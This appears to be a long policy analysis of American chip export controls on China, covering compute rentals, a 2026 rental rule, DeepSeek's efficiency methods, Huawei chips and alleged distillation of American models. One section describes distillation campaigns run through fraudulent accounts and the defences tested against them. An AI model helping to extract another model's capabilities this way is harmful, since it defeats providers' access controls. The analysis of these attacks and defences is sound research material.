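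Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027 and smuggling another 7 per cent, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). According to ServerNews, the forecast was that rentals would grow from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million, while China's total would grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million. Rentals' forecast share for 2026 is therefore 22 per cent, close to ChinaTalk's figure of one fifth.

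On those numbers, China would have about 5.4 million H100-equivalents in 2027 from its own factories and legal imports. Renting and smuggling would add more than 60 per cent. Their real contribution could be smaller, because without them China might have made or legally bought more chips.

### Megaspeed

Chip smuggling and computing rental can be hard to tell apart. Megaspeed International, a Singapore company founded in 2023, openly rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. American authorities also suspect it of sending Nvidia chips to China.

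Much of the public case against Megaspeed rests on a count of its chips. Bloomberg reported that by November 2025 the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia inventoried the company's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000. That left some 50,000 unaccounted for, most of them apparently Blackwells. Some could have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia did not count. Epoch AI includes the missing chips in its list of alleged diversions but allows that none may have reached China. In the Supermicro case, where there is an indictment, it assumes that at least $1.25 billion worth did.

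Megaspeed denies diverting chips and says it complies with American export law. ChinaTalk reports that the Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation, and it puts the company's reported purchases at $7.5 billion or more. By the end of November 2026, no court had ruled that Megaspeed broke the law.

The affair has nevertheless changed American policy. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and a leading opponent of chip controls on China, resigned as chief executive in November 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) links his departure to scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed. Commerce came under pressure to act, and within days BIS released a rule on rentals it had long delayed. ChinaTalk reports that President Trump then pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, which it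 did.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attributes the initiative for its new rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided. The rule became public on 16 November and took effect three days later.

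Its main provision requires anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips to get a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere outside the United States, that rents Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. National Law Review calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100s, or 223 of its newer B300s, would exceed the limit. A frontier training run uses many thousands of chips, so the limit applies to far smaller operations too.

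To prevent evasion, the limit applies to a customer's combined work across connected data centres and covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Chip sellers must find out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre refuses to answer, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

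A separate provision, aimed at smuggling, now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers the risk of diversion there too high. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files regular reports. This exemption lets American cloud companies keep building in these countries and also gives them an advantage over local competitors. In the text of the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on their chip supply.

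BIS also made it harder for Chinese companies to design advanced chips and have them made abroad. According to ChinaTalk, the chipmakers TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to customers including TikTok's owner ByteDance and the search company Baidu.

The rule has two gaps. Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the United States, because the rule applies only to chips that have left the country. They can also rent chips freely abroad for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the videos or products that an app shows its users. ChinaTalk reports that DayOne, which runs the two largest rental sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. The exemption covers only computing used exclusively for recommendations, but the same chips can train a language model, so enforcing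 it requires checking how they are used. Chris McGuire, a commentator on ChinaTalk's podcast, warned that a broad reading of the exemption would create a very large loophole.

### Effects by the start of December

In early November, after American officials raised concerns, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent before it was required to. On 19 November the House of Representatives disclosed that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS had returned the applications without a decision. According to ChinaTalk, approving them would have roughly doubled the computing power that China rents.

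Chinese developers expect delays. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with Moonshot AI as saying that the company, which usually releases a major model every six months, could take a year or more between releases if it lost all its overseas computing power. Another developer, Z.AI, has fallen behind schedule, partly for other reasons.

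The Moonshot forecast comes from unnamed sources and describes a complete cut-off. The rule does not impose one, since BIS may grant licences and data centres in the United States remain open. Doubling the interval between releases also would not double Moonshot's distance from the frontier. If a company releases a model every six months, its newest model is three months old on average. With yearly releases, the average would be six months. If each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before, the average gap would grow by three months. It would grow by more if the models were also weaker.

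Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the capability gap could reach nine months, but attributes this to a combination of the chip controls, China's immature chip industry, and American efforts to prevent distillation.

The rule affected data centre owners in Southeast Asia sooner. The Business Times reports that some began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting a B300 fell 7 per cent in less than a month, from $7.72 an hour to $7.19. International Business Times UK's *China Threatens Retaliation* reports that shares in two Malaysian companies exposed to data centre construction fell nearly 20 per cent. In Shanghai and Hong Kong, investors sold shares in AI developers and bought shares in Chinese chip makers.

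Enforcement had barely begun by 1 December, and existing operators still had more than two months to obtain licences. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said on 29 November that Washington would tighten controls again if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. Huang was due to testify to House and Senate committees that week. China's government had condemned the rule and promised unspecified "necessary measures".

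### What a leaky control can still do

Export controls can slow a rival even when many chips get past them. Smuggled servers can cost 1.5 times the manufacturer's price, or even double, and they often arrive in batches too small for a frontier training run. Renting chips avoids most of these problems, so the rental rule could matter more than another crackdown on smugglers.

ChinaTalk estimates, using a model, that for every 10 per cent of China's rented compute that the rule stops, China's frontier compute will be slightly more than a month further behind by the end of 2028. If the rule stopped half of the rentals, the delay would be between five and six months. If exemptions, licences and hidden customers meant that it stopped only a fifth, the delay would be little more than two months. Uncertainty about how much the rule will stop accounts for about half the spread in the model's results.

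These delays are in compute, and the models themselves are likely to be delayed less. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, Chinese models are so far only about six and a half months behind American ones, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. Chip controls would be better at limiting how many people or businesses a Chinese model can serve, since every user takes up computing power however the developer obtained the model.

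The controls have also been slow to catch up with evasion. Nvidia's A800 and H800 stayed on sale for most of a year before BIS blocked them. BIS took three years to close the rental gap left by the 2023 wording, and Chinese developers trained several generations of models in that time. The naval powers took even longer to limit cruisers after 1922, but cruisers took years to build. A developer can train a model in a few months on rented computing and keep it permanently.

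Chinese companies could now rent computing in Virginia instead of Johor, which would at least let American authorities inspect the work. They could also rent through companies whose Chinese ownership is harder to trace, or spread their work across small, unconnected data centres, though that would make large training runs difficult. BIS, which expects about a hundred more licence applications a year, will have to find these companies with a licensing staff that ChinaTalk already considers very slow.

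Enforcing the controls will also require help from governments that never agreed to them. Malaysia has recorded 385.7 billion ringgit (about $95 billion) of data centre investment since 2021, much of which depends on foreign customers. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Singapore said it would not let companies use the country to evade foreign export controls, but it also asked Washington to protect legitimate business. Both governments have reason to cooperate enough to avoid American penalties, but less reason to look hard for violations by paying customers.

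## Training on the answers of restricted models

A developer short of chips can also save computing power by training on the answers of a richer competitor's model. American companies try to prevent this. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and both Anthropic and OpenAI restrict customers' use of model answers to train competing models. There is good evidence that Chinese developers have trained on American models' answers anyway, but how much they gained is far less certain.

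### How distillation works

A developer sends a set of prompts, such as maths problems or programming tasks, to a strong model, the teacher. It records the answers, with as much of the teacher's reasoning as it can get, then discards the poor answers and trains its own model, the student, on the rest. Given a prompt and the beginning of the teacher's answer, the student assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the teacher's actual next token. The error is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* falls. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total error, until the student handles new problems much as the teacher does.

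In the original form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, a student model learned from a teacher model's probabilities for all possible tokens. Companies that sell access to a model do not reveal enough of these probabilities for outsiders to do this. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, therefore argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data" is a better name for what developers use now.

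*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used answers from OpenAI's o1 model to improve an open-weight model from Alibaba. In November 2024, the researchers described selecting about 5,000 of o1's answers, translating them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and building 10,750 training examples in two languages. They could then reuse the examples without paying OpenAI again.

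Copying answers is usually an early stage of training. The best models then go through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program checks the results, and training strengthens whatever led to success. A teacher model can write the problems or grade the attempts, but the student has to make the attempts itself, and generating them takes most of the computing in this stage, according to Interconnects. The developer also needs a base model to start from, and computing power for experiments and for serving users. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the Chinese company now called Z.AI, use much more computing for experiments than for final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

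### What a student learns

Narrow skills transfer well. In *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026), researchers trained a student model with 8 billion parameters to predict how a crowd of readers divides its attention over a document. The student learned to reproduce the combined scores of five frontier models on 10,000 documents. It did as well as the best single frontier model, within the margin of error, but slightly worse than the five combined.

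Results on mathematics depend on how hard the problems are. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on worked solutions from commercial OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it scored between 52 and 55 per cent, compared with 3 per cent after training on questions and final answers alone. On MATH, a set of competition problems, worked solutions raised the score only from 11 per cent to between 12 and 16 per cent. The GSM8K gain may partly reflect an ability the model already had, since Meta, which made the model, has reported a score of nearly 78 per cent for its own fine-tuned version.

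The size of the model being trained also matters. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the R1 reasoning model, used R1's answers to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Epoch AI compares these smaller models' scores on AIME (a mathematics contest for strong school students), MATH and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

| Model | Parameters in use | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
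| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the largest student has far fewer parameters than R1, which has 671 billion in total and uses 37 billion for each token. The smallest student achieves most of R1's score on MATH but less than half of it on AIME. On GPQA, it does little better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing among the four options.

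A better training recipe may not make up for a student that is too small. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) used a teacher that called a model up to 85 times per problem. A student with 1.7 billion parameters stayed below the teacher even with different data mixtures, longer training and more of its weights adjusted, but one with 4 billion passed it. A developer that wants to copy broad abilities therefore has to train and run a large model, which takes chips.

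Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that a model trained on another model's answers is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as building biological weapons. This is plausible, since coding answers, for example, would contain few refusals of dangerous requests, but Anthropic gives no test results.

Epoch AI has tried to estimate how much computing distillation saves. On GPQA, the Qwen students matched models that used several times as much computing in pre-training (the first and longest stage of training), and on MATH the saving was far larger. The evidence is thinner for a broad range of abilities. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of its recipe, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on the saving. It tentatively concludes that distillation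 could reduce the computing a developer needs several-fold overall, but doubts that this would close a tenfold gap. If the saving were threefold, for example, a developer with a tenth of its rival's computing would perform like one with three tenths. The saving also shrinks as the student nears its teacher's level, because less is left to copy.

### The American accusations

In February 2026, OpenAI told members of the House select committee on China that it had seen evidence of continuing attempts by DeepSeek to distil American models, according to Defense One (2026). On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said all three had sought Claude's strongest skills,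 mainly reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within a day.

Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses and account data. It said it had traced some of the data to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched some to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own systems. Anthropic published its totals, an account of its reasoning and one approximate example of a prompt, but no logs or account records that an outsider could check. Its account is detailed enough to take seriously, but Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with the companies it accuses, sells the models in question and campaigns for chip controls.

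The totals imply very different benefits for the three companies. Interconnects considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter to a major model. If exchanges averaged 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. Epoch AI suggests about 100 billion tokens for MiniMax, and notes that developers have distilled R1 with about 4 billion. Anthropic counted exchanges, not tokens, so all the estimates for Claude depend on guesses about how long the exchanges were.

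On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies took the accusations further. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the "critical core" of their development. The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Shepard's Bloomberg report, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (2026).

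The agencies published lists of the American models that each company allegedly used and the skills it wanted. They did not publish samples, quantities for each company or an explanation of how they knew. They say that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on data it collected between late 2024 and mid-2025 from models that included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek had also released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the data was allegedly collected. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but they do not say so. Moonshot's list includes an open-weight OpenAI model, which the company was free to use.

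According to the agencies, Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 in July, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, concludes that Fable 5's answers probably had no effect on K3. Moonshot could have added some of them in the last weeks of training, but most of K3's abilities must have come from earlier work, which may have included training on the answers of older American models.

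### Chinese documents and the Chinese reply

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, and published its findings on 17 November 2026. Unlike Anthropic and the agencies, Reuters could cite statements by the people who did the work. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate AI agents. Reuters also found that companies had built software to automate such work and hired specialists to prepare the material.

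These records show that the practice is common, but they contain little evidence about the most capable Chinese models. Researchers who publish their methods are also unlikely to be the ones using false accounts. Much of the research Reuters describes is aimed at smaller, cheaper models, which the Chinese government wants for the country's factories. In January 2026, eight government agencies issued a policy on AI in manufacturing that supports distillation, though Reuters found no official instruction for companies to distil American models.

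American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment. After the September advisory, China's embassy in Washington called the accusations a deliberate attack on the country's AI industry, and a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman attributed China's progress to self-reliance, CNN reported.

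The Chinese officials are right about the technique. American developers distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and some also train on the output of competitors' models. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's output to train models at his company xAI. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American laboratory Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its own model. Thinking Machines could do this legally because Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5's weights.

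But the defence that the training method is ordinary does not address Anthropic's complaint about access, which is that companies used false accounts and broke terms of service. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, found Chinese papers on making distillation harder to detect, many by researchers with ties to the military or the defence industry. Some Chinese developers seem unsure what is allowed. One person told Reuters that they had asked the industry ministry to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection of training data.

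### Sanctions and safeguards

Congress and the Trump administration have threatened penalties. A bill introduced on 15 April 2026, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would require the government to assess such campaigns, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* recounts. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" where distillation amounted to theft. American firms need a licence to supply a company on that list.

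The government had put no company on the Entity List for distillation by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). In a related case, a government committee approved adding DeepSeek to the list in 2025, but the administration delayed the listing to avoid raising tensions with Beijing (The Straits Times, *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*, 2026). So far, the distillation dispute supports Iklé's doubts that governments are ready to punish violations.

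American companies have moved faster than their government. They look for unusual usage, check customers' identities and share warnings with one another. They can also hide a model's reasoning or give suspected copiers less useful answers. In October, Anthropic added safeguards that make Claude's reasoning harder to extract. The agencies advise companies to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about altered answers, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. Otherwise, an evaluator could unknowingly test a weakened model.

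These defences are imperfect because a single question from a copier looks like any other customer's. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested distorting answers, planting errors in them and limiting what they contain, and found these methods generally insufficient to prevent distillation. Making answers less informative can also drive away paying customers. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) aims instead to let a company detect later that another model has trained on its outputs. A reliable test would not stop the copying, but it could give outsiders better evidence of it than Anthropic or the agencies have published.

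One report suggests that safeguards against distillation have begun to hinder rivals. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date, two people told Reuters. One of them blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards, according to The Business Times, and said that the new American limits on rented computing could push the release into 2027. Both sources are unnamed, only one linked the delay to the safeguards, and Z.AI did not immediately comment. Such a large model also needs a great deal of computing, so a shortage of chips could explain much of the delay. Z.AI still released a new model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, built on an existing model a quarter of the size of GLM-5.5.

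### Whether copying was necessary

An American official told Reuters that Washington sees large-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. The White House said in an April memorandum, quoted by Asia Times, that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

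Showing that a company needed copied outputs to build its model takes more than proof that it copied them. It also takes evidence that the outputs improved the final model and that the company had no other way to reach the same level. The published experiments test whether outputs improve a model, but only on student models with at most tens of billions of parameters, a small fraction of the size of GLM-5.5. The most direct test would be to train the same large model with and without American outputs and put both versions through the same reinforcement learning, but nobody has published such a comparison at the frontier.

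Developers have alternatives to training on restricted models' answers. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) notes that DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it examples of reasoning. The process was less efficient and the model somewhat erratic, but it learned to reason. Beren adds that American companies pay human experts to write out solutions, and that China has plenty of experts who could do the same. He thinks Chinese developers copy because it is much cheaper. He works at Zyphra, an American company that also trains on other models' outputs, so he has a stake in the question.

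Lambert reports that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that teams building open training recipes have struggled to benefit from using the newest models as teachers. If so, a Chinese developer could replace some of Claude's answers with those of an open-weight model. Lambert also expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's performance.

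Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. A company that relied on copying would always lag, because it could not learn from a model before its release. But a company that did its own research with fewer chips would probably lag as well, so the gap does not settle whether Chinese companies rely on copying.

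Evidence of how developers fare after losing access would be more informative. In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, Kevin Xu, who visited Chinese laboratories, predicts that losing access would cause a temporary setback. He expects independent developers to suffer most, because large technology companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have valuable data of their own.

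## Cheaper training and home-made chips in China

Some Chinese developers have responded to the chip controls by training models with less computing and by moving to Chinese chips. DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, has made substantial progress on both. It released its V3 model in December 2024 and the reasoning model R1 a month later. On 27 January 2025, as investors reacted to how little computing V3 seemed to have needed, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, a record one-day loss for any company.

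### How DeepSeek saved computing

V3 is a "mixture of experts". Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts. A routing function sends each token to eight of them, and one additional expert handles every token. The model therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If V3 used all its parameters for every token, the total would be 18 times as high.

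DeepSeek also reduced the memory that V3 needs to produce text. A language model stores a record of every earlier token so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new word. With V3's 128 attention heads (the parts that relate tokens to one another), a standard design would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 stores a compressed version of 576 numbers, a 57-fold reduction, and reconstructs what it needs. Many developers already used a design in which heads share records, which would take about 2,048 numbers, so the saving over common practice was roughly fourfold.

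Most of V3's training arithmetic used 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. These take half the memory, and chips built for them can multiply them about twice as fast, but rounding errors can spoil the training. DeepSeek limited the errors by scaling small blocks of numbers separately and adding up the results at higher precision. The company describes V3 as the first proof that the method works for an extremely large model.

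Other changes dealt with the slow connections between DeepSeek's H800 chips. Slow connections are a serious problem for a mixture of experts, because the experts are on different chips. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers and wrote software that sent data while the chips were still calculating.

DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The usual method needed a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate an answer's likely score. DeepSeek instead had the model attempt each problem several times and compared each attempt with the group's average. Suppose four attempts out of 16 are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the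 steps in the right answers more likely. The output of an early version trained only this way mixed languages and was hard to read. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek fixed this by starting with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and adding further rounds of training afterwards.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips. The main stage took 2.664 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), or a little under two months. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and the final stages took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total, 2.788 million, by an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour to get a training cost of $5.576 million.

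The number of hours is believable. To finish in that time, each H800 had to average about 340 trillion operations a second, roughly a third of its rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. Other developers have matched that efficiency in large training runs, so DeepSeek could have finished when it claimed without hidden chips.

The V3 report states that its price leaves out earlier research and experiments. The price also excludes salaries and, because it assumes a rental rate, the cost of buying the 2,048 chips. Nor does it cover training the early R1-series model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning. DeepSeek later put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, using the same rental rate. Neither figure is comparable with an American company's annual spending on research, although many commentators made that comparison in early 2025.

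The NSA, CISA and FBI, which accused DeepSeek of distillation in September 2026, also call its $5.6 million figure "misleading" because it omits the cost of data taken from American models. It may omit that cost, but when DeepSeek published the figure, only a few of the models the agencies list were available, mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o. At OpenAI's late-2024 list price of $10 per million tokens, 100 billion tokens of GPT-4o's answers would have cost about $1 million, so the missing cost would be large only if DeepSeek had collected hundreds of billions of tokens by then. The agencies give no quantity for that period.

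### DeepSeek V4 and Huawei

DeepSeek's next generation, V4, took more computing to train but needs less to process long texts. The larger model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion training tokens, which by the same rule implies roughly three times the training computing of V3. V4-Pro processes a text of a million tokens with 27 per cent of the calculation per token and 10 per cent of the stored memory that its predecessor, V3.2, needs. It merges the records of neighbouring tokens into single entries. Some layers then look up only the most relevant entries, while others merge far more tokens into each entry and use all the entries. The most recent tokens stay uncompressed.

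DeepSeek also worked out how fast the connections between chips need to be. For V4-Pro, each gigabyte per second of connection speed supports 6.1 trillion operations per second. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second therefore needs about 160 gigabytes per second, and faster connections add little. The first American controls relied partly on limiting connection speed. DeepSeek's software for overlapping calculation and communication ran on both Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend chips, and made inference 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as strong alternatives.

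Running a technique on both kinds of chip doesn't establish which kind DeepSeek used to train V4. In June 2026, the Shenzhen government made the clearest claim about training on Ascend chips. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reported that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips had carried out post-training on V4-Pro. Post-training covers the stages after a model has learned from its main body of text, and is much easier than training from the beginning. It accounted for about 0.2 per cent of V3's GPU-hours, though developers now spend a larger share on it. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) covered the same project and noted that Chinese chipmakers had done well with inference but were struggling with training.

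Software is a large part of the difficulty. Developers have spent years writing and correcting programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Epoch AI described the Chinese equivalents as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, and expected Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years wherever they could get them. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released versions of its main software libraries for Ascend chips. Shan and Patel, analysts at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describe this as a trade in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026). Huawei lacks a leading AI developer to prove its chips, and DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". The analysts now consider Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028.

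TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites a Chinese newspaper's report, based on unnamed industry sources, that DeepSeek will train its next-generation model on Ascend. That would be a stronger test of Huawei's chips, but it is still a plan, and DeepSeek could fall back on Nvidia chips if training on Ascend goes badly.

### Making enough chips

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system, from 2025, joins 384 Ascend 910C chips with optical links. Each chip can perform about 0.8 quadrillion operations per second, compared with about 2.5 quadrillion for each of the 72 chips in Nvidia's GB200 rack of the same period. On paper, the Huawei system is about 1.7 times as fast as the Nvidia rack (300 quadrillion operations per second against 180), but it uses roughly four times as much electricity, which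 China can supply. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst, told Global Times that adding chips raises a system's computing power but that its running cost determines how widely people can use it.

Connecting more chips also requires making more of them. Huawei's main manufacturer is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the finest chip patterns, and the Netherlands has not allowed it to sell them to China. SMIC instead uses older machines and exposes the same layer several times, which adds steps and ruins more chips. Xiang also named the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck. His admission is somewhat more credible because he made it to a state-run newspaper that usually stresses China's progress.

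High-bandwidth memory is the other constraint. Processors need it to receive data fast enough to run at full speed, and two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of it. The United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. Huawei has since announced memory of its own design for its Ascend 950 chips, but it may not be able to produce that memory on a large scale.

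SMIC reported capacity for about 1.12 million wafers a month at the end of September 2026, up from 1.02 million a year earlier. That figure is a poor guide to AI chip output, because it is stated in eight-inch equivalents and covers all SMIC's products, most of them made with older processes. Estimates of Huawei's output of Ascend AI chips vary widely. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. A 910C's rated speed is about four fifths of an H100's, so meeting the plan would have added about 470,000 H100-equivalents, or about a tenth of the total that the Institute for Progress expected China to have in 2026.

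Huawei also got chips from outside China. The think tank CSIS estimated in 2025 that Huawei had used front companies to buy more than two million Ascend processors from TSMC, in Taiwan, before TSMC discovered the scheme. Each 910C contains two of these processors, so evasion may have supplied as many chips as several years of SMIC's early production.

China's government has protected the market for these chips by discouraging purchases of American ones. In July 2025, soon after Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in the chip. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for China. Buyers that can get Nvidia chips have little reason to put up with Huawei's software, so keeping Nvidia out gives Huawei customers,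 though it makes work somewhat harder for Chinese developers in the meantime. Ma Jihua, another telecoms analyst quoted by Global Times, expects that a long halt in shipments of Nvidia's Hopper chips would speed up the switch to Chinese chips. Companies that had planned to run models on the H200 would have to revise their plans.

### Did the controls cause the innovation?

Economists call invention driven by scarcity "induced innovation", an idea John Hicks set out in 1932. If the controls induced it in China, they helped create a more capable rival. Jensen Huang of Nvidia made this argument in May 2025, when he called the controls a failure. Business Recorder quotes him as saying they gave Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster. Huang knows the market well, but Nvidia had lobbied against the wider American chip rules and stood to gain billions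 of dollars from sales to China.

Researchers without Nvidia's stake have made similar arguments. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) examined Hunyuan-Large, a model that Tencent was able to power with H20s, which were then legal to buy. They argue that efficiency gains like Tencent's had eroded the advantage Washington built with its controls. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a legal paper against racing ahead without safeguards, cites a Brookings article that makes the same case about DeepSeek. It also cites a CSIS warning that customers will design American parts out of their products, which would reduce the revenue American firms spend on research. But another CSIS study it cites, of thirty firms, found no harm to innovation.

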